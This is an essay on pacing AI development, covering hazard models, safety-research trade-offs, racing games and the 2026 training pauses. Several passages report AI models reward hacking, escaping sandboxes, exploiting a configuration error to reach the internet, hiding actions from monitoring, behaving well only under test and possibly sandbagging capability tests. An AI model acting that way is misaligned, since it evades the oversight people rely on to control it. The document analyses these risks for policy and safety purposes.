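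Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because even a small annual hazard adds up over time. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again.

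One reason to expect the future to be safer is that a sensible society spends more on safety as it gets richer, as in Jones's models. Risk could then rise at first and later fall, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last.

The argument holds only if everything that affects risk, including safety measures, speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve at a fixed pace. For example, if technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard over all future time is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of survival. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5 and safety measures don't speed up, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

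Advocates of pacing worry about a similar case, in which AI improves too quickly for safety research to keep up. Pacing would slow capabilities while safety work continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such selective measures can reduce risk, and give the example of supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens.

Step hazard, the hazard from new technology, further complicates the argument. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) assume that it is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months, so the total stays the same. If the power is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard and halves the number of months, so the total doubles.

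Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude, in a later version of their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that progress can be too fast, but that the safest speed is above zero whenever existing technology carries any risk. The abstract of their December 2025 version adds that the safest speed may easily be high. This is a good argument against a permanent halt, but a much weaker one against spending an extra year or two on safety work, particularly if the risk from existing technology is low.

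### Seventeen months of safety work

Gan calculates how much safety work a slowdown would need to make possible. He models the period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research.

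A regulator promises that the chance of losing control of AI will never exceed about 5% a month across three leading companies, and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up. The company therefore has at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to reach the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months when all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the work would take a little over 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan supposes, even 30 months wouldn't be enough, and no policy could keep both promises.

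Seventeen months of all-out safety work would leave only 13 for building the AI, which took 18 months at full speed. Gan's solution relies on computing power quadrupling in a year. The company first spends 12 months on safety research alone. It can then repeat its original 18-month programme, reaching every advance exactly a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research.

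| Policy | Safety productivity, compared with Gan's main assumption | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then computing power shared with customers | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

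The fall in risk from 75% to 8% slightly understates the policy's effect, because the two figures assume different levels of productivity. At 69% productivity, the risk at full speed would be above 75%.

Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is only 13% because AI services become far more valuable later. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the policy, although the company would have no customers to help pay for it. The policy in the last row has a smaller loss and looks more realistic, but customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

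### How far to trust the 8%

Gan says that these numbers follow from judgements, not measurements. He took the 75% risk at full speed from the AI Futures Project, along with its view that a regime of independent safety assessments would lower the risk to about 40%. He treated that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated that safety research at its usual scale must remove 8.3% of all later danger each month to produce such a fall. The model therefore can't confirm that delay works, because he assumed that it does when he built it.

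Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which estimated a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and every hazard fell in proportion, the policy that leaves an 8% risk would instead leave about 0.6%.

Safety research could be far less productive than Gan supposes and still justify some delay. At a 10% risk of extinction, a year's delay is worth accepting if it removes about a fifteenth of the risk, even if AI would prevent every death and only people now alive count. Safety research would achieve that by removing about 0.6% of the remaining risk each month, a fourteenth of Gan's figure, provided that waiting itself carried almost no risk. That seems a modest requirement, though nobody can yet show that safety research meets it.

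The more doubtful assumption is that lessons from early models will still protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capabilities rise, the year-long policy can't deliver both promised results, even at the productivity Gan assumes. He also leaves out any danger after the final model arrives.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down increases the risk of catastrophe. One rule Gan studies reserves most computing power for customers and safety, which stretches the 18 months to 30. In that case, it raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes researchers use models that are 21 months old, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. It raises the risk by 16.8 points because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

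### Should the extra time come early or late?

Bostrom recommends building AGI quickly and pausing just before launch, because researchers can learn more from a finished system. In Gan's main scenario, it's better to pause at the start. An immediate 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. About three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, so researchers can apply what they learn in an early pause before most of the danger arrives. During a late pause, people are already exposed to a dangerous model.

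Gan then changes the assumptions in Bostrom's favour. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If half of early knowledge is lost instead, delaying the pause by two months lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. When he makes both changes, the best pause begins after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one.

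Starting early therefore has little downside in this scenario, even if Bostrom is right about how researchers learn. But the scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, so even an early pause would come after the models of 2026. Gan's results don't show that developers should have stopped sooner.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People can also use extra time to find out how dangerous a technology is. They can learn by doing, which means building or deploying more of it and seeing what happens. Without any expansion, they can still learn by waiting, for example as researchers study existing models or side effects slowly become visible. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) examines how quickly to adopt a technology while society learns about its harms by waiting.

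Suppose a new system is equally likely to bring society a gain of 100 or a loss of 300, and can't be withdrawn once it is in use. Releasing it today has an expected value of −100. If a year's study would show which kind of system it is, and the delay would reduce any gain by a tenth, then waiting and releasing it only if it proves beneficial has an expected value of 45. A company that keeps the gains but bears none of the losses would still release it today, because it expects to gain 50 by releasing now and only 45 by waiting.

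If nobody can learn anything without using the system, waiting a year only delays the decision. In that case, a small trial might be better, as long as it is small enough that a failure would be survivable.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. A regulator faces a company that may know more about the dangers, and that cares less than the regulator does about the harm to everyone else, or more about the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that protects society most if the company's knowledge and motives turn out as badly as possible.

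The best rule is a limit on how far the company may go by each date, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose if it ran the company with only its own information, which stops a reckless company from going faster. If a company goes slower than the limit, it must think it worth waiting to see whether bad news arrives. Society has more to lose from bad news than the company does, so it also benefits from the wait.

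Society therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator made all the decisions itself. No rule can guarantee a better outcome, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

Among the rules with the best worst-case outcome, a limit of this kind is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to change partway through. The regulator might have reason to change a six-month pause fixed in advance, because people might learn after two months that the system is safe, or after six that it isn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result still holds if waiting also gives researchers time to make a dangerous technology safe.

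The proof covers a single company that can't break the limit, so it leaves out rivals and cheating. A rule with the best worst-case outcome may also do worse on average than a riskier one. The regulator also needs evidence reliable enough to adapt to, which is hard to get from models that detect tests and behave well during them.

When a slowdown adapts to evidence, nobody knows in advance how long it will last. Gan's monthly limit on risk creates similar uncertainty, because companies must slow down whenever they would otherwise exceed it. In his main scenario, the limit delays AI by a year. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power make the delay predictable, but they expose people to more danger if safety research is less productive than expected.

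### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

Bostrom worried that AI might leap ahead after a pause, because computing power and better methods would accumulate during it. People call this build-up an overhang.

Gan's model supports part of this worry. If a company pauses for the first 12 months while its computing power quadruples, it can then do research twice as fast as when it stopped. By his formula, it would finish after about 23 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause would delay it by only about five months.

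In his scenario, the pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. This is because waiting at the start is nearly harmless, and the company later moves quickly through the levels where each extra month is most dangerous. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the existing model is already too dangerous by then.

But that result depends on steps being equally dangerous at any speed. If a step taken twice as fast were twice as dangerous, and nothing else in the scenario changed, the early pause would raise the risk by about 3 points instead of lowering it. So if haste makes each step more dangerous, the overhang objection is strong against a pause in which nobody learns anything and after which there is no limit on speed.

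A limit on speed after the pause would answer much of this concern. Under the policy that left an 8% risk, the company also had four times as much computing power after a year, but it used only an eighth of that for capability research and advanced at the original pace. The accumulated computing power allowed more safety research. Without a limit, competition would push companies to spend the extra computing power on capabilities.

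Carlsmith notes that governments can monitor large data centres more easily than research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a given amount of hidden computing power can produce a more capable model, so a long slowdown becomes harder to maintain. He also worries that a sudden release of progress could harm a society that has had no chance to get used to it. Releasing existing models gradually during a slowdown would help society adjust, but it wouldn't stop anyone from improving algorithms in secret.

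## Does it help if one developer or one country slows down alone?

A speed limit works only on developers who keep to it. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer or country goes slower although its rivals haven't agreed to. Critics make four claims against this, and often run them together:

1. Rivals fill the gap, so dangerous systems arrive at about the same time anyway.
2. The careful developer loses revenue, staff and influence over standards.
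3. An authoritarian country gets ahead.
4. The total risk doesn't fall, and it rises if the careful developer was the safest one.

The first three could all be partly true while the fourth is false. A company might lose customers by slowing down and still make the world somewhat safer.

Amodei accepts the third claim. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him saying "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

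### How much time does a lead buy?

Whether the first claim is true depends on how far behind the others are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces an estimate from Amodei's November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei was explaining how much a company loses by delaying six weeks, and a close race makes that loss look larger. But other evidence also suggests that leads are short. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly after training it with a fraction of the computing power.

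Suppose the leading American company would build a dangerous model in January 2028, its nearest American rival in April, and the first Chinese company in October. If the leader stops for good and nobody else changes speed, the model arrives in April, three months later. If every American company stops, it arrives in October, nine months later. If safety research removed 8.3% of the remaining danger each month, as Gan assumes, three months would remove 23% of the danger and nine months 54%. But the research helps only if the first company to build the model uses it.

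In this example, the rival arrives in April whatever the leader does. The delay would be shorter than three months only if the leader's decision sped the rival up, perhaps because customers and researchers moved to it. The decision might also slow the rival down, because a company with nobody ahead of it has less reason to hurry.

Carlsmith calls a slowdown "burning a lead" when it uses up a developer's advantage without letting anyone overtake it. In the example, the leader could spend almost three months on safety and still finish first. This answers much of the second claim as well as the first, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead. If every developer races to gain a lead it can later use this way, the leads may be very short.

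He calls the more drastic choice "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even though others will overtake you. A developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it with everyone.

A long halt would let much smaller rivals catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years. Research might also slow down during a pause, or speed up if AI did more of it.

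### What does a careful developer lose?

80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. That is plausible, but such losses have so far been hard to find in the data.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, then released GPT-6 Astra in September. Willison reported that Astra scored 61 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index. That was no higher than OpenAI's previous model and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Meta's newest model was also ahead. A few days later, Artificial Analysis revised the index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place. Because the revision changed the ranking so much, we can't use it to measure how the pause affected OpenAI's competitive position.

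OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. This extra computing is still needed after a pause ends, so a rival that skipped the monitoring would have a lasting advantage.

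Investors have not abandoned the companies that slowed down. Anthropic paused some of its training and testing in the summer, yet in November it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. But the listing is weak evidence of how investors see its latest delay, which Amodei announced 11 days later. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's value had by then fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion, during a wider sell-off of AI shares.

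A developer can also slow down without losing its influence. A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. But Anthropic was still at the frontier when it announced the delay, and other developers might ignore a company that had fallen two years behind.

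A developer that pauses alone will probably lose more ground later than it would now. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month on it. If one of them had AI that made its research three times as fast, that competitor would gain the equivalent of three months of research at today's pace. A company that expects to have to slow down alone at some point therefore has a reason to do part of it early.

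### Does an authoritarian country gain?

If one American company slows down alone, another American company will probably benefit most. America's lead over China shrinks only if the slowdown affects whichever American company is in front. The third claim is therefore a much stronger argument against a law that binds every American developer than against one company's decision to wait.

Even then, the effect depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If every American company paused development for six weeks, they would lose between a ninth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. A two-year pause would eliminate the lead.

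Carlsmith worries that democracies could regulate their own developers while authoritarian countries don't, and that one of those countries could then gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that the trade-off is real.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes how this fear could lead both countries into disaster. In its account, Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system. The argument holds only if being first brings an enormous and lasting advantage.

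Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let a country completely dominate the others. They also think that racing would make nuclear conflict more likely and safety research less likely to succeed. If winning did allow complete domination, the race would be even more dangerous, because rivals would have a strong reason to attack before the leading country built AGI.

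Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should prioritise both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts, and avoid provoking a race. Some safety measures, such as better security, reduce a country's lead only slightly. Others reduce it a lot, and the fear of an authoritarian victory remains the best argument against taking those measures alone.

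### A game between two developers

An invented example shows when slowing down alone makes sense. Two developers share a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If one goes fast and the other goes slowly, the fast one gets 80 and the slow one gets 20. A fast developer adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that hits both, and a slow one adds 0.5 points. Each would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe.

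If both go slowly, the risk is 1%, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. The other results follow in the same way.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You go slowly | You get 40, rival gets 40 | You get −5, rival gets 55 |
| You race | You get 55, rival gets −5 | You get 10, rival gets 10 |

Whatever the rival does, you get 15 more by racing than by going slowly. The rival can make the same calculation, so both race and get 10 each, although both would have preferred that they both go slowly and get 40 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

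Racing always gains a developer 30 more of the market and adds 1.5 percentage points of risk, so the gain and the added risk balance when the loss from a catastrophe is 30 ÷ 0.015, or 2,000. If the loss is larger, a developer does better by slowing down even if its rival does not. With a loss of 3,000, for example, a developer facing a fast rival would get −55 by going slowly and −70 by racing.

A loss of 2,000 is 40 times an equal share of the market. Many people would consider their own death at least that bad, yet executives who worry about extinction keep racing. They may think their own company adds very little risk. If racing added 0.15 points instead of 1.5, the break-even loss would be 20,000.

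The fourth claim is false in this game, because the risk falls from 4% to 2.5% when one developer slows down and the other keeps racing. The claim would be true if the fast developer took on enough extra risk in response to cancel the reduction. If its response cancelled only half the reduction, slowing down against a fast rival would still lower the risk, but would be worth the lost business only if a catastrophe cost more than 4,000.

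### When both would rather wait

Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It may be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave.

The example above becomes a stag hunt if the danger depends mainly on whether anybody races. Suppose the risk is 1% if both go slowly and 4% if either or both race, and a catastrophe would reduce your payoff by 1,500. If your rival goes slowly, you get 35 by doing the same and 20 by racing. If your rival races, you get −40 by going slowly and −10 by racing. Each developer therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

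In this version, slowing down alone does nothing for safety, because one racer creates all the danger, but a shared slowdown is much easier to keep up, because neither side gains by breaking it. In the first version, slowing down alone does improve safety, but a shared slowdown is harder to keep up. If a lone slowdown is useless because a single reckless developer can destroy everything, as critics say, then each careful developer should want to slow down if the others do.

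Carlsmith gives an example with two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, rushing is probably the better choice for yours too. If it isn't, rushing lowers the chance of survival from 90% to 50%, so to justify it you would have to value a world your country led at least 1.8 times as highly as one the two countries shared.

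He doesn't claim that the real race works this way. A developer or government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever others do, even if they offer to slow down together. But he thinks pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because if each side assumes the other will race, both will race.

### Racing models with more developers

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can neglect safety to get ahead. In the model, extra teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

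A simplified race between two teams shows the effect of hostility. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the higher score, its skill minus its safety level, wins. The leader's skill is 0.2 higher than the follower's. If each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because at any higher level the follower could win by being less careful. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

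If each team thinks a safe victory by the other is three-quarters as good as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. The follower could still win by cutting its own level to 0.6, but it does just as well by letting the leader win, since three-quarters of 0.8 is also 0.6. The same lead now allows a safety level four times as high because the teams mind losing less.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that information can increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to cut corners on safety than one that can only guess. This supports caution about publishing capabilities, though not necessarily about publishing safety methods.

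*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model that adds limited resources, which firms have to divide between speed and safety. In this model, firms in a market above a critical size race even though achieving AGI would leave them worse off on average. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

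Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, presents the research as evidence that the answer may depend as much on economics as on technology.

If a developer drops out, having fewer firms in the race may reduce the pressure to hurry. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list the entry of a cautious public developer among the policies that can help in some conditions, which suggests that a careful competitor can sometimes do good by taking part. Neither model measures the real race, so neither can show whether Anthropic should stay in it.

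### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have made their safety commitments depend partly on what others do. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 so it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

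A promise like this can support restraint. In the first version of the game, a developer that races against a slow rival gets 55 instead of 40. If the rival also races from the next round on, both get 10 a round. The developer gains 15 once and then loses 30 in every later round, which is worth it only if it values each round less than a third as much as the one before.

But the threat works only if there is a next round, and the first developer to reach AGI might gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Rivals must also be able to see who broke the rule. If two careful companies have promised to be as safe as everyone else, a third that cuts corners frees them both from that promise, and a false rumour that it has cut corners has the same effect.

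The size of the lead is also a problem for Anthropic's condition. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a rule that requires a pause only when there is a significant lead may hardly ever apply. Yet in November, Anthropic went further than its policy seems to have required by delaying its next model in what Amodei described as a close race.

### What did the companies pause in 2026?

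Both companies stopped some work during the year without waiting for an agreement.

| Developer | What stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments used for a late stage of training | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
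| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Less than five weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September; no end date reported |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
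| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November; no end date reported |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Most of the pauses affected this stage, where models learn to act as agents and where reward hacking arises.

None of these pauses stopped a company's work entirely. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products during its summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new safety requirements, while still holding back some smaller experiments.

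Anthropic's first stoppage came before the summer's attacks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company explains that it had been producing training environments faster than it could check them. During the stoppage, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, ranging from broken tasks to ones that models could cheat on. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It built its new real-time filters during the summer pauses.

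This is good evidence that a company can do useful safety work alone in a few weeks. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra completed unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. The tests used different scenarios, and neither can isolate the effect of the pause.

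The summer pause also failed to fix OpenAI's containment. On 20 September, little more than three weeks after the large run restarted, OpenAI paused again because a research model had exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environments the company built for its models.

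Eleven days was enough to find and repair serious weaknesses, but probably not all of them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several more, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

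OpenAI took a different kind of step when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns about it. OpenAI gave up sales by holding the model back, but a company can still use an unreleased model internally.

Anthropic's November measures went furthest, at least on paper. Besides delaying pretraining, the company suspended general releases and moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Amodei called the delays costly but expected smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time.

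It is hard to say whether rivals gained from these delays. OpenAI and Anthropic both had training on hold in the summer, so neither could take full advantage of the other's pause. Anthropic's newest delay had barely begun by early December, so it had little time to affect anyone's results.

### Would rivals copy a slowdown?

A developer that slows down first gives up very little if its rivals follow, and events in 2026 give some hope that they would. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three intrusions by its models. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of precautions, such as checking that a task is solvable before giving it to a model.

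These examples mostly concern security practices, which companies can share without falling behind their competitors, so they aren't good evidence that one company will copy another's decision to train more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training at about the same time because each had found dangerous behaviour in its own models. In their November reply, Altman and Brockman proposed future limits rather than a matching six-week delay.

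Competition may also have weakened the example Anthropic set. Its waiting period for new models is 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. If a company whose chief executive publicly argues for a slower pace waits less than a quarter as long as he recommends, one can't expect less worried companies to do much more on their own.

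Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety when it conflicts with speed, and pacing across the field, which it says needs coordination between industry and government. Its conduct fits this distinction, since it was willing to accept a delay of weeks on its own but wants a mechanism that would apply to everyone.

### "Others will do it anyway"

A company that answers calls for restraint by saying its rivals would race anyway is making a prediction. Its rivals may be making the same prediction, and it may be true only because everyone acts on it. To use it as an argument against slowing down, the company has to show that the others would race even if it slowed down.

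A rival that thinks the danger is imaginary won't slow down just because a competitor does. The same prediction is harder to defend about companies whose leaders have publicly said they want a slower pace and who blame competition for their failure to slow down.

Even if others race, one more racer can add to the danger. Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The total risk is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one drops out. If both would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method they share, dropping out reduces the risk much less. Carlsmith also mentions a moral reason not to race: a developer may consider it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else would have done so.

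The best case for staying in the race is that a careful developer might win and prevent a worse outcome. In Carlsmith's example, it is better to win with a 50% chance of extinction than to let a rival win with a 60% chance. But a company that uses this argument has to know that it is safer than its rivals, and if every company believes that about itself, most of them are wrong.

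## How could developers and countries slow down together?

If every developer slows down by the same amount, none loses ground to a rival, and none has to prove that it is the safest. In the two-developer game, each developer got a payoff of 40 when both went slowly and 10 when both raced.

Each developer or country could gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, so the agreement needs a limit that outsiders can measure. Companies that promise only to be "responsible" can each decide that they already are. Someone also has to check that everyone keeps to the limit, and the penalty for breaking it has to outweigh the gain. The companies would probably need legal permission too, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they make or sell.

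### Amodei's three steps

As a first step, Amodei proposes that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how they are trained. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

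In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The steps need not follow this order strictly.

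Evaluators need to be inside the companies because much of the danger arises before release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a check on finished products would have missed it. But the evaluators' access is of limited use to outsiders if they can't publish what they find. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment, so a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a bargain would have had to rely on METR's judgment.

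### Four ways to set a limit

Amodei would leave the exact thresholds to a government agency. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more specific and sets out four rules the US government could impose. The group spent about a week developing them after the July employee letter and calls them tentative.

The simplest option is a pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training. The group sees this as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation.

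The second rule sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would publish the code and results of everything they did with the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to build stronger models would then be funding research that its competitors could use for free. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and researchers would then learn less about the models that matter most. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publishing rules worked.

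Under the third rule, a stricter form of Anthropic's waiting period, AI researchers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably have access to each model before researchers used it to build the next one. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research should find this rule fairly easy to accept, because if they are right, it would do little to slow research.

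The fourth rule limits risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below, say, 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if governments can carry it out well, because it rewards companies for being safer, not just slower. A company could advance when it had strong evidence of safety, or choose a less efficient design that was easier to control.

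The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be much worse.

| Rule | What auditors would have to see | How a company might get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Whether all computing power serves outside customers | Stockpile training data beforehand |
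| Minimum shares | How much computing power goes to customers and to safety | Buy training data from a "customer" that made it with the company's own model |
| Nine-month lag | What work each internal model does | Disguise research as testing or safety work, if the rule exempts those |
| Monthly risk limit | Almost everything, including plans for the next model | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

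The AI Futures Project would begin with the pause, replace it with either minimum shares or the lag, and move to a risk limit when the assessors were ready. That order makes sense because the rules closest to the real aim are the hardest to enforce. Auditors can count computing power, so a false report is fairly easy to expose. But nobody can prove that an assessor's estimate of takeover risk is biased, and a government could use such estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit of 1% also means little if competent assessors can't agree whether the true figure is 0.01% or 10%.

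Minimum shares have a weakness too, because better algorithms can let a company do a lot with even 5% of its computing power. The group would have auditors track how capable the models are and adjust the shares. Companies might then train models to do badly on capability tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

The choice of rule also depends on whether foreign rivals slow down. A lag or a risk limit delays progress most when models are already very capable, which is useful if everyone follows the same rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulated a leading country that adopts one of these rules while another country races. Minimum shares cut the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 41%, but a risk limit raised it to 97% and a lag raised it to 87%, because the other country had almost caught up by the time both had very dangerous models.

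Everyone on the AI Futures team wants the government to test moderate versions of these rules now. They disagree about whether aggressive limits would do good yet, but agree that such limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

### A standards body for the industry

Someone also has to run the scheme. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, a private watchdog that polices Wall Street, funded by the industry and supervised by a government regulator (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

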